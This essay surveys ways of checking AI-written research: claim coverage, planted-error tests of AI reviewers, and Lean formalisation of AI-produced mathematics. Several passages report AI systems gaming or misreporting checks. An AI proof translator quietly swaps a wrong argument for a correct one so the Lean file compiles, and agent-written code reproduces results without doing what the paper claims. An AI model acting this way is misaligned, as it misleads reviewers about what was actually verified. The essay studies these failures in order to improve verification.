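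A rough calculation shows how such a gap could affect the 40-claim paper. Suppose its reported numbers are accurate as often as Kosmos's data analysis (85.5%), its conclusions are accurate as often as Kosmos's synthesis (57.9%), and errors occur independently. Even if all 32 checks pass and all four claims about method are true, the probability that the two unchecked numbers and two unchecked conclusions are all true is only 0.855² × 0.579², or 25%. The corresponding figure for random checks was 97%, although that calculation started from a different prior.

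Nobody seems to have repeated the Kosmos audit with the same split on a newer system. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey from September, still cites the 2025 figures and notes that they come from selected reports. Later systems may well have a smaller gap, or none.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside audit of Kosmos, examined only its larger claims. It tested three hypotheses in radiation biology by comparing the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random choices, and classed one result as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false. The false hypothesis was that activity in five DNA repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, the correlation was negative, and 76% of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. In the well-supported result, a gene called CDO1 predicted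 part of the radiation response in breast cancer cells better than 99.6% of random genes. A second gene in the same hypothesis did no better than chance.

A paper's claims about its method can also be wrong when its numbers are right. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 code repositories written by AI agents and found at least one mismatch between claims and code in 28 of them. In eight repositories, rerunning the code reproduced the reported results even though the code did not do what the paper claimed. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a related problem in simulated discovery tasks, where agents used reasoning that failed when conditions changed but still got results that looked right. This happened in 4 of 20 runs with one model and 3 of 8 with others. In both studies, a check on the reported number would have passed in these cases even though a broader claim was false.

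High error rates in conclusions can be avoided. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HydroMind*, gave an AI agent four open questions about modelling rivers and rechecked every claim it made that one approach was better than, worse than or similar to another. They recomputed each difference and read the code to see whether it had compared the right things. With general-purpose coding tools, 7 of 23 claims failed. Using the same language model, adding specialised modelling tools reduced this to 4 of 20, and adding a written research procedure as well reduced it to 2 of 41. That final 5% failure rate is lower than the rate for any kind of statement in the Kosmos reports. However, Fang and colleagues designed the tools they were testing and didn't check whether the results would hold on new data.

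These studies give reason to suspect that errors are more common in the conclusions and methods, which checkers often leave until last. AI checkers may make this worse. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), four AI reviewers examined 72 data analysis projects and often caught coding errors that people had missed, but they were consistently worse than people at judging statistical interpretation.

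Choosing checks deliberately can be better than choosing at random if the checker targets risky claims instead of easy ones. At Kosmos's rates, five checks on background facts (treated as literature statements) would find at least one error 63% of the time, compared with 79% for checking both conclusions and three numbers. A compromise is to sample randomly within each kind of claim, check more of the riskier kinds, and report each kind separately. Sampling by weight also shifts checks towards conclusions, but important claims are not necessarily the most likely to be wrong.

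### What the model assumes

The formula depends on how many false claims a faulty paper contains, which nobody knows before checking it. For five checks on 40 claims and a prior of one half, the predictive value is 53% if a faulty paper has one false claim, 57% if it has two, 67% if it has five and 82% if it has ten. A faulty paper may have many false claims when its errors share a cause. If a bug spoils ten reported results, a random check of five claims is likely to find at least one of them, but it is less likely to find an isolated mistake.

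The model also keeps the prior at one half as papers get longer, although a longer paper has more claims that could be false. Suppose instead that each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An 80-claim paper is then entirely correct with probability 0.98⁸⁰, or 20%. Five successful checks raise this to 0.98⁷⁵, or 22%, only because five fewer claims could be false. A successful check on one claim is evidence about the others only if errors tend to occur together, for example because some authors or AI systems are more careless than others.

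Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that some claims in real documents matter more than others, which their model ignores. One way around this is to apply the formula only to the claims that matter. The 40-claim paper has 16 claims besides its background facts. If a faulty paper has two errors among those 16, five random checks on them give a predictive value of 69%, compared with 57% when the checks are spread over all 40. Adding more background facts would not lower the 69%, because the formula excludes them.

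Finally, the model assumes that a checker who examines a false claim always recognises it. If the checker instead has an independent 30% chance of missing each false claim, a paper with two false claims passes a check of all 40 claims 9% of the time, and the predictive value of full coverage falls from 100% to 92%.

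## Planting errors to measure how good the checkers are

A claim can count as checked even if the checker would have missed a mistake in it. Researchers use planted errors, the counterpart of mutants, to measure how often checkers find mistakes. The result is the detection rate:

detection rate = planted errors found ÷ errors planted

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a claim, preferably one that a conclusion depends on.
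2. Rewrite the passage so that the claim is false or its support no longer holds.
3. Confirm that the change matters. An edit that leaves the claim true is like an equivalent mutant.
4. Give the altered paper to the checker without pointing to the change.
5. Compare the checker's comments with the planted errors and count the matches.
6. Give the checker an unaltered copy as well, and count the false alarms.

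Suppose the spam filter paper describes choosing the filter's settings on one set of messages and testing it on another. Someone plants an error by rewriting this to say that the settings were chosen on the test messages, which would inflate the score. A checker who objects to tuning on the test set has found the error, but one who complains that the test set is small has not. Whoever plants the error also has to change every other passage that describes the procedure. Otherwise a checker could notice that the passages contradict each other without knowing why tuning on the test set is a mistake.

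### Errors aimed at a paper's main claims

The method goes back at least to 2023, when Liu and Shah made 13 papers by hand, each with one deliberate error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated the method, starting with 623 papers from a leading machine learning conference. A language model listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote passages to insert one error undermining each claim. Each error had to be a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025.

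Many of the planted errors were too easy to find, so each model discarded those it rated obvious, then searched the altered papers for the rest and discarded any it found. These steps, and a test that the altered files still produced a PDF, left 5% of GPT 5's errors and 32% of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues kept one error per paper from each model, which gave them 713 altered papers. Human annotators examined 59 errors from each model and accepted 57 of GPT 5's and 53 of Gemini's as real errors. The others restated an assumption or a limitation that the paper already had.

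Five models then searched the altered papers, and each could return up to ten passages, starting with the most serious. GPT 5 found 39.1% of the planted errors, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35.2%, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found between 20% and 23%. When only the first passage from each model was counted, GPT 5 had the highest rate, at 9%.

These rates are low partly by design, since the filter had removed the errors that a good model finds easily. They also understate how many errors a model can find with repeated attempts. GPT 5 found 31% of the errors that it had written and then missed during filtering, although the scoring was more lenient the second time.

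### Severity and false alarms

*FLAWS* had no unaltered copies, so it can't show how many of the other passages were false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) included unaltered copies. It used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all too recent for the models to have seen in training. Each paper had four versions, the original and three altered copies. Each altered copy had four planted errors, one each in a citation, a number, a piece of mathematics and the general text. There were 357 errors in all, in three grades of severity.

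A subtle error in a number might change the upper end of a range from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A clear one changed "4 minutes" to "6 minutes" in a sentence saying that a new method had cut a 13-hour calculation by a factor of about 200. A blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies from 14 to 140.

The table shows some of the results. The instructions were a single sentence asking for a referee report, a 471-word list of what to look for, or a manual of almost 6,000 words. "Wrong comments" is the share of comments on the unaltered copies that were clearly false alarms.

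| Reviewer and instructions | Astrophysics errors found | Wrong comments | Machine learning errors found | Wrong comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, manual | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, manual | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
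| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, list | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, manual | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It combines models from three companies with programs that check arithmetic and algebra, and it downloads and reads the cited papers.

A detection rate depends on both the model and its instructions. For Gemini on the machine learning papers, changing the instructions raised the rate from 11% to 51%. Companies have also released stronger models since these tests, so the figures apply only to the named versions.

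False alarms can change which checker looks best. GPT-5.5 found more errors in the astrophysics papers with the short list than with the manual. But on the unaltered papers, about one in six of its comments was wrong with the short list, compared with one in thirty with the manual. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were wrong on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine learning papers.

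The share of wrong comments can mislead too. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false alarms with the one-sentence instructions and 9 with the manual, but its share of wrong comments rose from 9% to 13% because its total comments fell from 131 to 69. Someone deciding whether to use a checker would probably also want the number of false alarms per paper, which here is less than one.

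An unaltered copy of a paper can still contain real mistakes, so somebody has to decide whether each comment on it is a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues gave most of that job to AI judges. On comments about the general text, correlations between pairs of judges were only 0.32 to 0.58. The judges agreed much better about whether a review had found a planted error, with correlations of 0.90 or higher, because they had an answer key. One of the researchers rechecked the detections for a single paper and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132, rejecting five detections that the judges had credited. Nobody rechecked the false alarms by hand.

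Citation errors were the hardest type to find in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system in the table found more than 29%. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with the manual each found 58% without opening any of the cited papers, slightly more than Skepthical's 53%. The models can apparently detect many misquotations of that literature from memory. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did, so a checker's access to a source is not evidence that it consulted the source.

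### Comments that match and comments that don't

On the psychology papers, Litvak's best system was GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, which found 71 of his 100 planted errors and made 512 comments. The same model without extended reasoning found 66 and made 704 comments, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and made 227. Litvak didn't assess the comments that matched no planted error. Some of them may be correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own. But a detection rate without a false-alarm count favors systems that comment more, because each extra comment is another chance to match a planted error.

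The opposite problem occurs when a checker notices an error but doesn't report it. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to review papers while keeping a log of claims and open questions. They tested it on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, and counted an error as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness. The trained model found 27% of the errors. The best competing reviewer, from the AI Scientist v2, found 21% using Qwen3.5-397B, a model about 50 times larger. The trained model had recorded some of the remaining errors in its log but left them out of its review.

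These systems wrote general reviews, whereas the models in *FLAWS* were told to look for errors. Liu and Shah had found that GPT-4 did better when they asked it specifically to find errors. Comparing the 27% rate in one test with the 39% rate in the other is therefore a poor way to judge which checker is better.

### Checking a paper with and without its records

Some errors can be found only by checking the logs, such as a change to the spam filter's score from 94.2% to 95.2% everywhere in the paper. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records help. The researchers' AI system had built a program that classifies variable stars and written a report on it. They took 50 claims from the report and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. They repeated this with five different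 selections of 25.

An auditor using the model GPT-5.6-Sol then had to identify which claims misrepresented the research. Queen and colleagues scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of falsified claims it flagged and the share of its flags that were correct. Its F1 was 0.965 when it had the project's complete records and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was of little use for finding errors of this kind.

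The organisation of the records also mattered. The same auditor did less well with records from two other research systems, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one case, where the evidence was spread over several experiments, three auditors all missed the removal of a warning that an agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. Queen and colleagues designed both the test and the record format that did best in it, though their system kept its lead when they adjusted for the difficulty of the falsified claims.

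Half of the claims in this test were false, probably a much higher share than in most papers. Suppose a checker finds 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. Given 25 false claims and 25 true ones, it would flag 24 of the false claims and one of the true ones, for an F1 of 0.96. In a 40-claim paper with two false claims, the same checker would flag an average of 1.9 false claims and 1.5 true ones, so 44% of its flags would be wrong.

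Queen and colleagues also tested people, giving eight machine learning researchers an hour each to find errors in an AI-written paper with 36 planted mistakes. Four had the paper and its code, and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had the project's records and an AI audit agent that could answer questions about them.

| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
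| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate per person | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, although four people per group is a small sample. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from having an AI assistant of any kind. Even with both, the average participant missed nine in ten of the planted errors. An hour is short for a technical paper, and the researchers had removed the easiest errors beforehand, along with some that were almost impossible to find in that time. Still, a signed statement that an expert spent an hour on a paper is weak evidence that its claims are true.

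### Coverage multiplied by detection

Multiplying weighted coverage by the detection rate gives a rough estimate of how much of a paper's error the checks would catch:

share of error weight caught ≈ weighted coverage × detection rate

The 40-claim paper has a weighted coverage of 40%. If its checkers find half of the false claims they examine, they catch about 20% of the error by weight (0.4 × 0.5). If the paper had two false claims, each with a 20% chance of being caught, it would pass 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

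The formula is a simplification of a longer one. Give each claim a weight w and a probability p of being false. Let c be 1 if somebody has checked the claim and 0 if not, and let d be the chance that a check would expose the claim if it were false. On average, the share caught is about

(sum of w × p × c × d) ÷ (sum of w × p)

If p is the same for every claim, it cancels out. If d is also the same, it moves outside the sum, leaving weighted coverage.

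Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. In the Kosmos audit described earlier, syntheses were wrong about three times as often as data analyses. Suppose the method claims and conclusions in the 40-claim paper are three times as likely to be false as its facts and numbers. The facts and numbers have a weight of 54, of which 48 has been checked. The method claims and conclusions have a weight of 66, and none of them have been checked. The share of errors caught then falls to 0.5 × 48 ÷ (54 + 3 × 66), or 9.5%, less than half of the first estimate.

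Detection rates also differ between kinds of claim, so a rate measured on arithmetic shouldn't be used for citations. Using a separate detection rate and error rate for each kind of claim, where enough data exist, reduces both problems.

A subtler mistake is to count coverage twice. The formula uses the chance that a checker finds an error in a claim it has examined. Most of the experiments above instead measured the chance that a checker finds an error that could be anywhere in the paper. A checker that examines half of the claims and finds 80% of the errors in them will find about 40% of the errors in the paper. That 40% already accounts for coverage, so multiplying it by coverage again would give 20%, which is too low.

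Skepthical's results show how much the choice of claims can matter. Its citation checker picks up to ten important statements per paper, reads the sources behind them, and then examines up to three more that look suspicious. Zubeldia and colleagues examined which part of the system identified each planted error in the astrophysics papers. The citation checker identified only 11 of the 21 citation errors that appeared in the reviews, and other parts found the rest. It missed errors mainly because it never selected the altered statements. The part that checks numbers identified 27 of 36 and missed the others mainly for the same reason. For these two parts, checking more claims might help more than checking each one better.

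To separate coverage from detection rate, a test has to record which claims the checker examined. Suppose 12 of 20 planted errors were in claims it examined, and it found 9 of those 12. Its coverage of the planted errors was 60% and its detection rate was 75%. Overall it found 45% of the errors, the same as a checker that examined all 20 and found 9. The first checker needs more time, but the second needs to be replaced.

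### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many natural errors a paper contains, a method known as error seeding. Suppose someone plants 20 errors and a checker finds 10 of them, along with 6 errors that the authors made themselves. If the checker finds natural errors as often as planted ones, those 6 are about half of the total:

natural errors ≈ natural errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

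This gives 6 × 20 ÷ 10, or 12, so about six natural errors remain. (Someone also has to remember to take out the 20 planted ones.)

With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. If checkers find 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 27% to 73%. The six natural errors they found would then imply a total of between 8 and 22, and the range would be wider if it included the role of chance in finding those six. Someone also has to confirm that the six are real. If two of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 12 to 8.

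A single overall detection rate can hide differences between types of error. Suppose ten of the planted errors were in numbers and the checker found eight of them, while ten were in methods and it found two. If four of the six natural errors it found are in numbers and two are in methods, the estimated totals are 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 errors in numbers and 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 in methods. The combined estimate is then 15 instead of 12, and eight of the nine remaining errors are probably in the methods.

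Litvak proposes this kind of correction to work out which errors are common in published papers. If checkers find only 10% of some type of error, he would assume there are ten times as many as they report. He adds that this probably won't work yet, because it fails for types of error that no system can find. Every system missed seven of his planted errors, and dividing by a detection rate of zero gives no estimate.

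### Are planted errors like real ones?

Both calculations assume that a checker finds natural errors about as often as planted ones. These experiments don't establish that, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Software engineers similarly worry that tests may not catch real faults as often as they catch mutants (planted faults).

Some planted errors aren't real errors, which can make a checker's measured detection rate too low. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and includes a manual audit of 40 of those errors. The auditors judged 33 to be valid, two not to be true errors and five ambiguous. If all seven doubtful changes were harmless, a perfect checker would find 33 of 40 and score 82.5%. A checker that found 24 of the 33 real errors would score 60%, although it had caught 73% of them.

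Zubeldia and colleagues required every edit to pass an automatic test, which confirmed that the text had changed and the file still compiled, but not that the change made a claim false. One edit removed "Schechter-like" from the description of a model taken from an earlier paper, which left the sentence vaguer but still true. Another changed a table entry from 47,279 galaxies to 47,269. This was supposed to conflict with a total of about 290,000 in the abstract, but a difference of ten is too small to affect that rounded figure.

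The subtle errors in the general text included typing mistakes, such as "affect" for "effect", which are easy to spot and don't make any claim false. In the machine learning papers, systems found 71% of the subtle general errors but only 45% of the clear ones, which included methods that contradicted the results and references to evidence that did not exist. Subtle general errors were a twelfth of the total, so they don't affect the overall rates much. But using the subtle category to predict how often checkers notice a small flaw in an argument would give too high an estimate.

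The designer largely chooses how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models found almost all of them, and he would have reported a detection rate close to 100% if he had stopped there. He had to revise the set several times, and the errors finally became hard enough when he deleted text instead of altering it. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis needed, and in another he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. *FLAWS* went further to exclude easy errors, discarding any that the model could find after writing them.

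One of the seven deletions that every system missed removed a statement that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they selected their results, and a careful reviewer would ask about it. But the original study had done both, so the altered paper contained no false claim. A deletion like this tests whether a checker notices missing information, which is worth knowing but is different from whether it can find a false statement.

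Even if each planted error is realistic, the mix of errors may not be. Litvak drew his errors evenly from 62 categories, and nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If checkers are worst at catching the most common kinds, the average detection rate across equally weighted categories will overstate the share of real errors they catch.

An alternative is to test checkers on mistakes that authors really made. Xi and colleagues describe a collection of 91 such errors in 83 papers, which people had to annotate by hand. They also point out that when authors withdraw a paper, their explanation often doesn't identify the exact error. Such a collection is also biased, because it contains only errors that somebody has already noticed. Still, running the same checker on planted and natural errors would give a direct comparison. If it found 60% of the planted errors and 30% of the natural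 ones, an error-seeding estimate based on those planted errors would be only half the true number of natural errors.

The hardest errors to imitate are those that affect a whole study. Queen and colleagues describe several that their system made on its own. In a study of immune cells, it grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as related. This undermined the conclusion of that round of research. The system also reported that one class of genes was especially suitable as drug targets. Much of that effect weakened after an adjustment for how thoroughly scientists had annotated each gene, and only the association with small-molecule drugs held up. In a study of home insurance, the system kept drifting towards causal claims when the data could support only descriptive ones.

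Changing a sentence or two would not produce errors like these. The mistake in the gene study is the choice of procedure, so every number could match its log and the text could describe the procedure accurately. The altered passages in *FLAWS* come closest, since an error there can extend over several parts of a paper. But the tables and figures still come from a sound study, so a checker may notice that the text no longer fits them, whereas when an AI system makes the mistake itself, the whole paper is consistent with it.

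With AI-written papers, a tester could avoid this problem by planting the mistake before the research begins, though none of these experiments tried it. For example, the tester could tell the system to group genes by their names, then let it carry out the study and write the paper. The result would be wrong throughout but consistent, like the natural error. Each planted error would require a full run of the system, whereas editing a finished paper takes little work. A tester would probably need both, with edited papers to measure how well checkers trace numbers and citations, and a smaller number of complete faulty studies to measure whether they question the method.

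## Mathematics, where a computer can check every step

The checkers in the previous section all missed some planted errors. In mathematics, a computer can catch nearly all errors if someone first formalises the proof, which means translating the proof and the statement it proves into a language the computer can check. The check fails if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones, so it covers 100% of a formal proof's steps. No other subject has such a complete check.

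For a paper or a collection of papers, the corresponding figure is

formalisation coverage = results with a complete formal proof ÷ results stated

A coverage figure for computer-checked mathematics has the same weak points as others. Somebody has to decide what counts as a result, and whether its formal version means the same as the written one.

### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Its core, the kernel, is a fairly small program that applies the rules of logic to each step. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean it might look like this:

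```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `by` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof, which here is only the word `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean treat the statement as proved. The file compiles with a warning, as would a file that used `sorry` to prove that 2 = 3. Mathematicians use the placeholder to sketch a long proof and fill the gaps later. Adding an axiom that assumes the hard part has much the same effect. Both problems are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether the proof, or any result it relies on, uses `sorry`.

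A wrong statement is harder to detect. Changing `2 < n` to `3 < n` would leave out cubes, but the weaker theorem is still true, and Lean would accept a proof of it under the name `fermat` because the name has no effect on the check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the formal proof produced by the AI company Anthropic takes up 13 million lines. A person can know that the theorem is true without reading those lines, but someone still has to read the statement to confirm that it is the intended theorem.

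Checking the formal statement of Fermat's theorem takes a few minutes. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them changes the meaning. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that begins by asking for the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 without warning, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that doesn't exist.

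### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, mentioned earlier as an example of verification debt, is the largest collection of mathematics with a reported formalisation figure. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also released Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that, by the repository's count, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

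OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

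None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean is good at detecting sign errors of this kind, because a later step would no longer follow. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have delayed more than half of the main results, but it would have kept the three withdrawn manuscripts from being released.

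Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Mowshowitz is more confident, arguing that OpenAI's own verification must be pretty good because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more by now.

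That argument depends on how many people have read the manuscripts closely, and they are hard to read. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, had a higher opinion of the ones he looked at and noticed that they cited other people's work better. Some of the manuscripts may have gone unchallenged mainly because nobody has worked through them.

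### What the 42% counts

A family can contain a principal result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42% is about 156 families. If only one manuscript in each of those families had a Lean proof, 22% of the 722 manuscripts would have one. If "main result" instead means the main result of each manuscript, 42% is about 303 manuscripts. A company representative said that about 50% of the results came out without full verification, which doesn't quite match the 58% implied by the 42% figure.

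Confirming a family's principal theorem in Lean supports some of the family's remaining manuscripts more than others. A manuscript that proves the same theorem another way has a true conclusion, even if its argument is wrong. A manuscript that derives a consequence of the theorem is less secure, because the derivation may contain an error.

Weighting the results by how much other work depends on them could raise or lower the figure. Suppose a paper has ten results, of which five depend on the first and the other four stand alone. If each result gets one point, plus one more for every result that depends on it, the first has a weight of 6 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 15.

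| Results with Lean proofs | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four that stand alone | 40% | 4 ÷ 15, or 27% |
| The first, and three that depend on it | 40% | 9 ÷ 15, or 60% |

In the withdrawn group, the manuscript with the sign error would have a weight of 3, and the two manuscripts that depend on it would have a weight of 1 each. A Lean proof of the first manuscript would have covered 60% of the group's weight, and trying to write it would probably have exposed the error. Lean proofs of the other two might not have exposed it, because a formal proof can assume an earlier result, and it then shows only that the conclusion holds if that result does.

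Calculating the real weighted figure would require a map of dependencies like those described earlier, including other people's papers that build on the release. One small sample suggests the figure could be lower than 42% for some readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. If that one was among the seven, coverage of the work he cared about was 14%. But the low figure may be due to chance, because if the overall rate is 42%, a random set of seven would contain at most one formalised result about 13% of the time.

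How far a result without a Lean proof can be trusted also depends on how many problems the model failed to solve. Suppose each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, and that in 1% of the cases where the model had no valid proof, it produced a wrong one that got past OpenAI's checks. The collection would then contain about 36 false results. Lean would have rejected them, so they would all be among the 216 or so families without a Lean proof, and about one in six of those would be false. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why Sutherland's request that OpenAI publish the unsolved problems is reasonable. Failed attempts don't weaken a result with a Lean proof, as they would the best score out of 20 training runs, because a proof found on the 4,000th attempt is as valid as one found on the first.

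### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month before the release, OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can blow up, meaning the solution breaks down after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the proof, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI published a paper and a complete Lean proof.

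Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean proof with the paper's proof and found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper's argument. They argue that this leaves the paper's proof unchecked, though they accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

One of their two examples is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined). The lemma limits how large the solution and its derivatives can be, given the size of the input F and its derivatives. The two versions are:

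- paper: the first m derivatives of the solution are at most a constant times the first m + 4 derivatives of F;
- Lean: the first m derivatives of the solution are at most a constant times the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The Lean version of the lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. This doesn't affect the theorem, where F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. But a mathematician applying the lemma to a function with only m + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the paper's version, which Lean has not checked.

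The extra derivative comes from a difference in how the two arguments bound a sum of waves. Both break F into waves, one for each point k on a two-dimensional grid. The paper bounds each wave's contribution by a multiple of 1 ÷ (1 + |k|)³, and the Lean proof uses a similar expression with a fourth power. A sum like this over a two-dimensional grid is finite for any power above 2, so the third power is enough. The paper's sharper bound therefore appears to be sound, if the earlier inequality it relies on is correct. The mismatch has probably left a true lemma unchecked.

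In the other example, the paper and the Lean proof bound the same pressure term differently. The paper's bound uses one measure of the flow's velocity, while the Lean proof's also uses a measure of how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. Neither bound can easily replace the other. The paper cites a known theorem for a key step, while the Lean proof uses an argument that needs only a simpler fact and was presumably easier to formalise from scratch.

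### Why the two proofs can differ

An AI system that only has to satisfy Lean can keep revising its translation of a proof until the file compiles, and nothing rewards it for keeping to the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a "proof" that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the factorisation gives −1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument as a Lean proof, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof compiled. A reader who saw only the wrong text and the successful check could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the text.

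The replacement test described earlier gives the same answer. If someone replaced the paper's argument with a bad one, the Lean proof would still compile, so the check covers the theorem but not the argument. Suppose a paper states one main theorem and 50 lemmas. The Lean proof establishes the theorem and 30 of the lemmas as written, but uses different versions of the other 20. Formalisation coverage is then 100% for the main theorem and 31 ÷ 51, or 61%, for everything the paper states.

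Bastounis and colleagues go further and hold that we can learn nothing from a correct formal proof about whether the written one is correct. They are right as a matter of strict logic, but the claim seems too strong if it means that a formal proof provides no evidence. A formal proof at least rules out the possibility that the written proof fails because its conclusion is false, and where a formal lemma matches the paper's, that lemma is also true.

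They also prove that no AI system can decide in every case whether a mathematical text can be faithfully translated, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). The proof uses definitions that are meaningful only if some equation has no solution, which no general procedure can determine. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but people can still check the translation of a single paper. Similarly, software engineers find mutation testing useful even though no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant.

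Starting to compare a paper with its formal proof may be fairly quick. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But they had already told the model which passages to look at, and confirming the differences by hand took much longer. They don't claim that these are the only two mismatches.

*Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, suggests writing the formal proof to match the structure of the text, which makes the two easier to compare. Each named idea in the text gets one definition under the same name, each lemma gets its own formal statement, and wherever the text cites a lemma, the formal proof must apply it. A tool can check the names as the proof is written. The paper presents this as a way to inspect parts of the match, not as a test of whether the whole translation is faithful. The approach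 also requires a longer and more detailed written proof than mathematicians usually produce.

### Checking the formal statements

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions by its Astra model to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs containing no `sorry`. The release made it unusually clear what readers still had to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main results, each with the name of its formal statement, its location and the axioms it uses. Readers checking whether the Lean statements match the manuscript's claims can start with these twelve instead of all 249 pages, though they also need to check the definitions behind them.

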